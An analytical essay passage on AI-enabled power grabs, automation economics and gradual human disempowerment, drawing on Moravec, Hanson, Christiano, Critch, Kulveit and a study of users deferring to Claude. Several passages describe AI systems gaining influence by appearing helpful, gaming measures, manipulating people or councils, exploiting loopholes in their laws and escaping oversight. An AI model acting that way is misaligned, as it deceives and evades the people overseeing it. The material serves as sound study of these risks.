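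### How much machines do in 2026

No government can yet replace its army with machines. In the war in Ukraine, drones came to cause a large share of casualties, but people still flew most of them, and others built, repaired and supplied them. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty. A leader who wanted to seize a large country today would still need a great many people to cooperate.

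Surveillance is closer to being automated. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full-time, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and relied on even more informants. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching people on a large scale, though it does not create the wish to do so. One analyst with good software might now do the reading that once took a whole department. Such a system could help a ruler find opponents, but someone would still have to arrest them.

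Civil servants also remain hard to replace. In 2025 Albania's prime minister appointed an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, saying it would keep corruption out of government contracts. The appointment was largely symbolic, but it illustrates Vinge's warning about group software, because whoever sets the system's criteria can influence who wins contracts.

The American military has already tested one proposed safeguard, a supplier's refusal. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day, with limits that it described as similar. A supplier's refusal can open a government's demand to public debate, but it cannot stop a government that has another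 supplier willing to meet that demand.

### When rivals have similar systems

Most powerful people would lose from someone else's coup, so they have good reason to prevent one. The LessWrong post suggests giving AI systems different allegiances so that they check each other, following James Madison's principle that ambition should counteract ambition.

This works only if the rivals are inside the ruler's own country. Foreign governments with equally good AI could keep a ruler from conquering them without helping the people already under that ruler. American nuclear weapons deterred the Soviet Union for forty years while Soviet citizens remained under one-party rule. Domestic rivals would also need some way to act on their AI's advice. A legislature with an excellent AI adviser might discover a plot early and warn the public, but it would still need forces that could defeat armed drones. Rival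 companies or generals might also agree to share power among themselves and exclude everyone else.

Rivals might not stay equal, either. In the accelerating case of the growth model above, a six-month lead gives about a 1.4-fold advantage in ability at the start and a 32-fold advantage by the tenth doubling. A company that had been only slightly ahead could suddenly have systems nobody else could match, before a court or legislature had finished its first hearing.

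Sienicki and Sienicki stress that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one must explain how the power becomes harmful and why people cannot correct it. 80,000 Hours explains fairly well why people could not correct it. It argues that strikes and uprisings would no longer be effective, and that AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. It is harder to say whether the rule would be cruel. A perfectly secure ruler would have less reason to torture opponents and might be generous because it would mean giving up so little. But such a ruler would not feel the fear that made Oman's rulers generous.

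### Whether controlling AI would help the plotters

Some ways of preventing a rogue AI would make a human takeover easier. In the race model, merging competing teams reduces the pressure to skimp on safety. A single national project would also be easier to guard. But whoever ran it would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

80,000 Hours gives a hypothetical example. The American government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a secret nine-seat council. The leading AI company gets three of the seats and also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, the company's systems quietly steer the council's decisions, and its executives never need to use force. Such a council would be poor protection because it would learn about the company mainly through the company's own systems.

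Government oversight has a similar drawback. 80,000 Hours warns that it could make a takeover by company leaders harder but one by officials easier. The 2026 bills would give American regulators the power to block dangerous models, and that power could also help a president punish a company that refused a political request. Court review and published reasons for each decision would limit this, provided that the president obeyed the courts.

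A plotter has to trust the AI, and 80,000 Hours thinks that fear of misaligned systems might deter some people from trying. If developers learned to make AI reliably obedient, that fear would disappear. But a plotter could also be wrong to trust the AI. One commenter in the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power themselves, because the plotter could not easily use humans to control them at the same time.

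Some measures reduce both risks. Tight security makes it harder for anyone to steal a model or tamper with its training, and a good audit could reveal a hidden aim whether a person put it there or it arose by accident. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could look for both kinds of hidden aim. Much would depend on who received their reports, since a president who alone read them could conceal a useful loyalty. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems, which would also let a legislature or a court check such reports for itself.

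## Whether people could live on what machines earn

Even if no small group seized power, people would need something to live on once machines did their work. In 1993 Vinge wrote that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs as the singularity approached, until the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" came true. John Maynard Keynes had popularised the term "technological unemployment" in 1930 for job losses that occur when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes thought this unemployment would be temporary, but Vinge meant a lasting kind, and in 1998 he specified that jobs moving to new sectors would not count.

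### Moravec's retirement plan

Three months after speaking at the same symposium as Vinge, Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, worked out how the unemployed might live. He expected robots with roughly human abilities between 2030 and 2040, and a world that had adjusted to them by about 2050. His scheme has six steps:

1. Robots take over the industries that produce essentials, such as food and manufactured goods. Almost everyone who still works does so by serving or amusing other people.
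2. Money stops flowing back to these people. A barber can buy bread today because farmers and factory workers pay for haircuts, but robots don't want haircuts. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.
3. People who own shares in the robot firms still collect dividends, and everyone else competes to serve them, like townspeople around a feudal lord. The majority votes to end this.
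4. Governments tax the firms and pay out the money as pensions. They lower the retirement age gradually until it reaches birth.
5. From then on, the main job of voters is to protect their pensions. Robots never get the vote.
6. Engineers build human law into the robot firms, so that the firms have no desire to cheat.

Moravec thought the American Social Security system could grow into this, since it would soon need money from general taxes anyway. He also mentioned an alternative from James Albus, an automation expert at the National Bureau of Standards, who had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said that despite his "free-market reflexes" he saw redistribution as the only answer, because there was no point in rewarding people for working harder if their best efforts could not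 match the machines.

In the sixth step, each firm would plan with an immensely powerful reasoning system, but a much simpler part of its software would set the firm's goals. Lawmakers would write company law, including human rights and limits on monopoly, into that simpler part. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding firms act together against a rogue one, by force if necessary.

Moravec also set limits on enhancement. People could improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth, in return for a payment large enough to set up a comfortable home in space.

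The pensions would become easier to afford as the economy grew. Suppose people's pay makes up half of all output and machines take over all the work. Replacing that pay would cost half of output at first, but only 5% once output had grown tenfold. The early years would therefore be the hardest, because wages would disappear before most of the growth occurred.

People would also be less important as customers than the scheme makes them seem. Robot firms would need human customers mainly to earn the money for their taxes, which Moravec expected to be their biggest expense, and those taxes would supply the customers' money. If the taxes stopped, the firms could trade with each other and ignore people, so all of people's power would come from their votes.

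### Where the plan could fail

Moravec himself saw several of the dangers, including that a community would drive its robot firms away if it taxed them too heavily. He told Blair that international rules could make a firm pay taxes to the people of whatever country it settled in, but countries would have to agree on those rules.

Competition for customers could also undermine people's power as voters. Moravec mentioned, almost in passing, that firms would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and manipulate people with subtle nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". A firm that can steer what people buy can probably also steer how they vote on taxes. Engineers could build a law against political manipulation into the firms, but they would have to define manipulation for minds that understand people better than people do, and Moravec admitted that the firms might sometimes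 find "creative interpretations" of their laws.

The most serious danger lies in space. High taxes on large or hazardous facilities would push firms to move their research to asteroids, where energy and materials are cheap. If the parent firm on Earth then failed, its research division would continue without taxes, customers or voters, and could rewrite its own laws. In *Superhumanism* (1995), Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Free to compete and grow, these machines would outpace the tame ones on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said.

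When Platt suggested that the system seemed fundamentally unstable, Moravec agreed and said everything would depend on how well people wrote the laws. This troubled him less than it might trouble others, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children. But even in his own account, the long, comfortable retirement he predicted for humanity was temporary. Under his rule about enhancement, the most capable former humans would also go to the one place where no law applies, which makes the danger worse.

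### Hanson's copied workers

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that engineers learn to copy human brains into computers before they can build human-level AI. He described a future in which people live on what they own rather than on government benefits they vote themselves.

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. If lawyers' pay is high, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. More copies appear as long as the work pays more than the minimum she would accept, so pay falls to about the lowest wage that any capable upload will accept. Only a few uploads need to be willing for pay to fall this far, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers might end up as copies of one person.

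An upload needs only hardware and power, so a wage that supports one might be far too low to buy the food and housing a person needs to live.

Total wealth would still rise, because the economy would have many more workers. People with a mix of investments, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, could gain more from their investments than they lost in wages. "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer," Hanson wrote. He advised readers to diversify and, if possible, to sell part of their future wages for other assets. Their descendants would be "a rich but marginalized lineage", holding a shrinking part of the world's wealth.

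Hanson returned to this world in his book *The Age of Em* (2016) and suggested that its economy might double every few weeks. At one doubling a month, $1,000 that grew as fast as the economy would become about $4 million in a year. Someone with no savings would still have nothing and would have no job to save from. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that only about 2% of the book concerned the lives of biological humans. He thought the share would have been about half if Hanson had really been neutral on whether uploads are as human as people are.

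In 1994 Hanson also asked why the uploads would not take everything. He answered that most societies contain groups that could seize power if they coordinated, but rarely do. In his example, short people could kill all the tall people, but they have tall friends and might wonder who would be next. Revolts are more common among groups that live apart or are enslaved. He therefore wanted uploads to live, work and borrow alongside everyone else, and thought it especially unwise to tax them very heavily or treat them as property.

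Moravec's plan does both to its machines. He thought it would be safe because engineers can build a robot that enjoys serving, whereas an upload starts with human wants. But under Hanson's approach, if uploads became full citizens, one person's million copies could outvote a city and might vote to tax the capital on which biological humans lived. Hanson acknowledged that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes.

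### What economists now expect

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) examines Moravec's second step more closely. It starts from the fact that machines and workers have mostly needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. So when investors build more machines, each machine earns less and workers become more valuable, which has kept the owners' share of national income fairly stable. If robots could use the hammers, investors could keep adding robots and hammers without running short of hands. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings and everything else productive except labour.

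Wages might still survive. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work but computing power is limited. A firm will pay a person up to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. Wages therefore stay above zero, but they stop rising with the economy, and the labour share (the part of national income that people receive for their work) falls towards zero. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, proves that total wages would be at least as high as before. His argument runs like this:

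1. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people do now. They would produce 1% of what all workers produced before AI.
2. In a competitive economy, nobody can increase output by moving workers around. So these workers must already contribute at least as much where they are.
3. Competitive wages equal what workers contribute, so total wages cannot have fallen.

The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the machines for them. Restrepo thinks AI would ease these shortages by expanding supply. In Moravec's free market, the same bidding drives people out of existence, so the outcome depends heavily on who owns the land.

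Restrepo's result also concerns the total, not each person. A skill commands a high wage while it is the last thing limiting production, but that wage drops suddenly once machines can supply the skill. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), emphasize such drops more. In their model, wages can rise for years while automation spreads and then collapse when machines can do everything people can. The fall can begin earlier if automation advances faster than new machines are built for the remaining workers to use.

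Restrepo's figures allow a rough guess at the timing. He estimates the world's computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so all the computers together would match at most 100,000 brains. If computing power doubled every seven months, as AI computing capacity has recently done, it would take roughly 10 to 13 years to match 8 billion brains. At that point, labour could receive at most half of all income in his model. The comparison is crude, because AI already does some jobs with far less computing power than a brain might need.

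If income goes to owners, it matters who they are. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of the publicly traded stock that American households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. On average, a household in the top 1% has about 2,700 times as much of this stock as one in the bottom half. Poorer people who have wealth often have much of it in their homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Small investors can rarely buy into private firms, whose share of American corporate capital grew from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

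Whole countries face the same problem. Poor countries have been able to catch up by combining foreign machines with their own cheap labour. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 2021 that this stops working when machines can run without that labour. Moravec had been more hopeful, expecting poor countries to attract robot firms with cheap sites and low taxes, since the firms would no longer need trained workers. But if every country can offer a site, competition will keep the taxes low.

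Trammell and Patel want a steep tax on capital that rises with wealth, and think it would need international agreement because capital can move. Rapid growth makes moving easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5% a year, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after roughly a decade. At 30%, this takes less than two years. They also worry that capital might move to international waters or outer space, much as Moravec's robot firms do.

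### A smaller share of a larger economy

People could become far richer and still own a shrinking share of the world, for example if their holdings grew by 25% a year while the economy grew by 30%.

| Years | Human holdings, compared with the start | Size of the economy, compared with the start | Human share, as a percentage of its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 14 | 68% |
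| 20 | 87 | 190 | 46% |
| 50 | 70,000 | 498,000 | 14% |

If people's investments also earn 30% a year and they spend a sixth of that on living, their holdings will grow by 25% a year, while firms that reinvest everything grow by 30%. After 20 years people will own 87 times as much as they did, but their share will have fallen by more than half, even if nobody cheats them.

The rest would have to belong to someone other than people, such as AI systems that own property or firms that no human controls. The law does not currently let an AI own anything. If that never changed, humans would legally own everything and would compete for it only with each other. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes one view, in which everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI, earns the same return, and keeps the same share of wealth forever. Trammell and Patel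 think this is too optimistic, because the rich save more and can invest in firms closed to others.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, expects the human share to shrink even in a peaceful economy. New kinds of capital would grow fastest, and the AI systems that created them would know much more about them than human investors did. No index fund can buy a part of every new firm. Even if newcomers captured only 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share would halve after 69 rounds, and Millidge thinks newcomers already capture more than half. Owners would also have little control over firms whose managers were faster and better informed than they were.

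Millidge cites as a precedent the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. Some readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this average includes only the families who kept their titles and estates, and leaves out those who lost everything to revolution or conquest.

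Britain's landowners mostly kept their property rights, but those rights became worth less as others gained political power. In 1909 the House of Lords, which landowners dominated, rejected a budget that taxed land, and two years later Parliament took away the Lords' power to block such bills. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% in 1949. A group whose share of the economy is falling can therefore lose much of its wealth through legal votes.

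People would be safer than the landowners because they would start with all the votes and could refuse to share them. But they would be worse off if they lost their wealth, because they could not earn it back in a fully automated economy, whereas an aristocrat's grandchildren could take jobs.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive without human labour. Even if nobody needs people for production, they might still be "sufficient for destruction", and their ability to do damage would give them a say in how the state divides its wealth. One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment that biological weapons mostly threaten humans, so they would frighten a state less and less as machines took over its work. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to reduce the number of people who could make it. The reply is persuasive, and it implies that people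 would keep the vote mainly through laws and institutions they set up while the state still needed them.

Property rights have the same weakness. A shareholder relies on courts and police to collect a dividend, just as a pensioner relies on a legislature. If the share fell to 46% of its starting level, a growing part of the economy would have no interest in paying for these protections, though the fall would not by itself remove either one.

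### What the labour data show

The clearest change by late 2026 is in how income is divided. The labour share in American business outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

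Recent AI cannot have caused most of this decline. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports a fall from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, before companies had capable language models to sell. Its levels may not be strictly comparable with the newer figures, but it shows a clear decline.

Pay can rise even when labour's share of output falls. If output rises from 100 to 150 while labour's share drops from 60% to 50%, workers receive 75 instead of 60. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI reduces the labour share once it can replace workers fairly easily, but it reduces wages only if it is a much closer substitute. So far, American figures fit the case in which labour's share falls but wages do not. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation.

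The effect on output is still modest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth since the end of 2019 at 2.3% a year, which is above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947. In the third quarter, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% with no increase in hours worked, but one quarter is too short to show a trend. Hours have risen by 0.4% a year since 2019, whereas widespread technological unemployment should make them fall.

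Even so, young people may be having trouble getting started. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records to find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. We would expect this if AI replaced textbook knowledge before experience. But technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and the two causes are hard to separate completely.

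Vinge's sign has therefore not appeared, at least in the United States, though the income figures look like an early stage of Moravec's second step. It is easy to see the sign too soon, as Moravec did in 1995 when he told Platt that European unemployment had reached about 15% and "essentially this will never reverse". The rate in the European Union was actually about 11%, and by 2025 it had fallen to about 6%.

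## How people could lose influence without any takeover

In Vinge's essay, a machine or a network wakes up, and the human era ends soon afterwards. Some later writers describe a loss of influence that requires neither an awakening nor a hostile machine. People hand over one decision after another because machines decide better or more cheaply, until people can no longer change where society is going. Even people with secure incomes would depend on firms, governments and media that machines increasingly ran.

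Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment". They use "disempowerment" to mean that people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, whether or not they survive. Their 2025 paper is the fullest statement of the idea, but Christiano and Critch had already worked out important parts of it.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly check whether his answer is right. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it mostly helps people pursue goals they can measure.

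A measure can improve when the thing it stands for does not. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them, so the police count 500. Better patrols might prevent 100 burglaries and cut the count to 450. A reporting form so tedious that only 40% of victims finish it would prevent none but cut the count to 400. If officials reward a system for lowering the count, it will choose the tedious form over better patrols.

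Christiano expects people to catch such tricks for a while and improve the measures. As society became more complicated, they would need machines to do this too, and would have to judge those machines by yet more measures. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors who wanted to change the world would have advisers who only convinced them that they had changed it. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people really would get richer for a time, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

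The other half of his essay is about AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out huge numbers of behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some systems might score well because good scores bring them the influence they seek. Giving more responsibility to the systems that seemed most helpful would not remove these, since they would gain influence by seeming helpful. A war or a cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures in machines that people no longer knew how to do without. Or there might be no visible disaster, and generals would one day find that their orders had no effect.

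Only the whimper is a loss of influence without a takeover. The bang requires machines with aims of their own, so it depends on much the same claim as the stories about a superintelligence with the wrong goal, though it involves many machines that are already doing jobs.

### Critch's walk to a restaurant

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch uses the analogy of a group walking to a restaurant to explain why it might not matter which company or machine takes each step in the process. Different people lead at different moments, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member. He calls this kind of pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it survives disturbances and does not depend on who plays which part.

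His main example is the pressure to produce more. He tells several versions of his story about automated firms, and people die out in all of them. In one version software replaces managers before engineers, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but some countries relax their rules to attract business. Their economies boom until stricter countries follow or lose importance.

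In the early stages, workers leave with generous retirement packages and goods become very cheap. The low prices make the firms hard to challenge in court, because under competition law, as Critch describes it, the main test is whether consumers are worse off.

If Critch is right, correcting one company or AI system would achieve little, because another would take its place. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve the AI systems. The race model supports a similar argument about companies that build AI, and Critch extends it to everyone who uses AI.

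### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. Their argument has six claims:

1. People live within large systems, such as economies, cultures and governments. These systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep the systems that way: deliberate human actions, such as voting, and the systems' need for human work and thought.
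3. If the systems need people less, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and machines may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually the means to stay alive.

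Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer a system, such as voting, going on strike or refusing to buy something. Implicit control comes from the fact that a system cannot run without people, so it has to keep them reasonably healthy, skilled and willing. For example, anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee without anybody having planned it for their benefit. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply the coffee because they want to earn money, and the customer has money to spend because somebody needs the customer's work too.

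Explicit control often depends on implicit control. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to withhold.

Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That also makes the claim hard to test. Retired people are a partial counterexample, since they do little paid work but rich countries spend heavily on them. However, they can vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to retire too. It is hard to say how pensioners would fare in a society where nobody worked.

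### The economy and culture

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so most production serves what people want. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this link between production and people's wants. People would earn less from work and so have less to spend, and machines would make more of the decisions about what to buy, whom to hire and where to invest.

Besides competition, several pressures could lead employers to replace people with machines. A skilled worker takes years to train, but a copy of a program costs only the computing power to run it. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but have few such obligations for machines. And if students expect machines to do the accounting, fewer will study it and fewer firms will train accountants. Firms would then automate partly because they could not find staff, even if the machines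 were not yet very good.

*Gradual Disempowerment* treats ideas, customs and stories as competitors that spread from person to person. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But all of them have needed living people to carry them, so a way of life that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a partly critical response, calls this a great point. If machines could create, recommend and pass on ideas without people, an idea could thrive while harming everyone who believed it.

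Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as "Sydney", a volatile and occasionally hostile character. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, and companies trained later models on data that included their writing. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model act like Sydney. This is a weak example of a culture that no longer needs people, because the character did little damage and became famous mostly through people. Developers also responded by training their models not to behave that way.

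The speed of change is another worry. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam, propaganda and addictive apps. A machine that tested millions of messages could find new ways to manipulate people faster than people learned to resist the old ones.

### How trouble spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that might let healthy institutions correct others can also spread harm. Governments regulate companies, for instance, and newspapers expose governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. Automated companies with growing profits could similarly use their money to influence laws that protect human jobs.

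A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state controls the media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what voters know about the state. Giving voters more power over the state also gives more power to anyone who can manipulate them. Each remedy relies on some part of society still working well for people.

This undermines the hope that checks and balances will work automatically, but it does not show that every part must fail. A court or newspaper that still served people could also use these connections to repair the others. The argument is strongest if the same pressure to automate affects all of them at about the same time.

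### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence on what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well, but most production serves machines' activities | People cannot afford land, energy or food |
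| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins while machines produce most of what people see | Machines manipulate people for ends that people do not understand |
| State | People vote, but have little effect on decisions | The state treats people as a nuisance to manage |

They compare the middle row's milder case to Indigenous cultures in North America today. Modern tools help Indigenous artists produce and share more elaborate work than before, but their cultures have little influence on the countries around them.

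Absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction in two ways. Machines could outbid people for land and materials, as in Moravec's free market, or the economy could stop maintaining supply chains that only people needed. Some things, including entertainment in virtual worlds, might remain very cheap even as food became unaffordable.

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the least certain. As with Moravec's pensions, a much larger economy could support everyone with a tiny share of its output, unless land and energy became much more expensive. Absolute disempowerment would therefore require people to lose their claim on even that share. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch nevertheless gives a 50% chance that people gradually cede control of the Earth to machines in a way that leads to extinction. He thinks the last people would most likely die between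 2040 and 2050.

### How one company might hand over control

A reader of Kulveit and colleagues wished their scenarios were more concrete. An invented furniture company shows how the steps might fit together. It earns 100 a year from sales and pays 60 for materials, 25 for staff and 10 for everything else, leaving a profit of 5. Its rivals adopt AI and cut their prices, so it has to cut its own to keep its customers. The table assumes that the company always sells the same amount of furniture and that, at each step, it has already taken all the earlier ones.

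| Decision that rivals have handed over | Company's sales at the new prices | Profit if it refuses this step | Profit if it takes this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 98 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Hiring | 96 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Strategy | 92 | 2 | 6 |

A company lets an AI system negotiate purchases with suppliers, and managers approve every order. Approval takes a day, and by then the best offers have gone. The managers decide to check only large orders, and later only monthly totals. They could still go back to having people negotiate, because the company still employs its experienced buyers.

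The purchasing system changes its plans every hour, and no personnel department can adjust staffing that quickly, so the company gives that job to AI too. The new system rates the buyers' jobs as unnecessary and leaves them unfilled as the buyers retire, and within a few years nobody at the company knows how to buy timber.

The directors still choose the company's strategy, but AI systems write the plans they choose between and supply all the figures. The directors reject the recommended plan twice and lose money both times. After that, they approve whatever the systems recommend.

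A company that refused all three steps would lose 3 a year, while one that took them all would make 6, only 1 more than it made at the start, because competition forced it to pass most of the savings on to customers. The directors kept their company in business and the customers got cheaper furniture, so everyone involved had a good reason to approve the steps.

Suppose the same thing has happened across the economy. Households have less to spend on chairs, and the strategy system recommends making racks for data centres instead. The directors approve, and their shares rise. So far, people have lost influence only in relative terms. If the firms that grow food and build homes also switch to supplying data centres and similar customers, people without large investments may be unable to buy what they need.

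Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not disempower anyone permanently, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the machines, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The furniture company's directors keep the right to decide, but they lose the staff who could replace the machines, and then the knowledge to judge the machines' proposals.

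The law could still require every furniture company to go back to human buyers, recruiters and planners. Prices would then rise from 92 to 100, or about 9%, and each company would make its old profit of 5. A country could afford this, although customers would complain and foreign companies that ignored the rule would undercut those that followed it. The legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI is moving beyond the law's reach because it is not a legal person, though a court could still fine the company that used it.

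Taking work back from machines would be much harder across a whole economy than in one industry. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano compared the machines to employees. He said that once people had delegated the world's work to 100 billion of them, humans would have no other options, and the machines could also stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

### Whether honest AI advisers would prevent it

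Suppose everyone had an AI adviser that served them honestly. The furniture company's adviser would still recommend handing over purchasing, because refusing would cost the company 2.5 a year. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly argues in an interview that Robert Wiblin summarised that ordinary competition leads to a race to the bottom even if your AI is perfectly aligned with you.

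But governments would also have honest advisers, who would warn leaders that the economy was heading for disaster, and leaders want to survive as much as anyone else. A few large countries produce most of the world's output and could regulate their companies if they agreed to. A country that looked after its people would not fall far behind one that didn't. If one economy grew by 30% a year and another grew by 29.7% because it spent 1% of its returns on its people, the second would be only about 11% smaller after fifty years.

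So competition cannot easily cause extinction unless some machines deceive their users or governments are unable or unwilling to act. Critch could accept this and still worry, because a machine that does exactly what its owner wants can harm everyone else. A factory owner, for example, may use an obedient AI to pollute more cheaply. If machines are honest, governments rather than engineers must prevent such harm, but Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to drift away from serving people's interests as well.

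*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to machines is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a trustworthy machine might give them more effective control over their situation. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice does not usually feel powerless. The comparison holds as long as the patient can change doctors and can tell whether the treatment worked.

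Another objection in the same response is that people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerged. By the time a coup or an AI takeover was obvious, it might be too late, but a gradual loss of influence should give more warning. Experience with slow environmental problems is mixed. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases that were damaging the ozone layer, and mostly did so. They have been much slower to cut carbon dioxide, because far more of the economy depends on burning fuel. Limiting delegation to AI would probably be more like cutting carbon dioxide, since delegation would be profitable in nearly every industry.

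### What people already hand over

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people were already giving up their own judgement to AI. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, let Claude make moral judgements, or let Claude make personal decisions.

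Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of use, they made up less than 1%.

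Some Claude users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a partner, sent them, and came back for more. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets a message may never tell Claude.

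In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but above average where they had come to believe something false. People apparently notice a bad decision more easily than a false belief. A company that relied on ratings to find such problems would miss many.

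These risks also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

The study also covers only one company's product and looks at single conversations instead of following people over time. The AI ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. The study measures what happens to individuals, not whether people as a whole are losing influence. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two. Before machines compete with people directly, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If the AI users win while letting the machine's values shape their work, a growing share of the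 world's work will reflect values that nobody chose.

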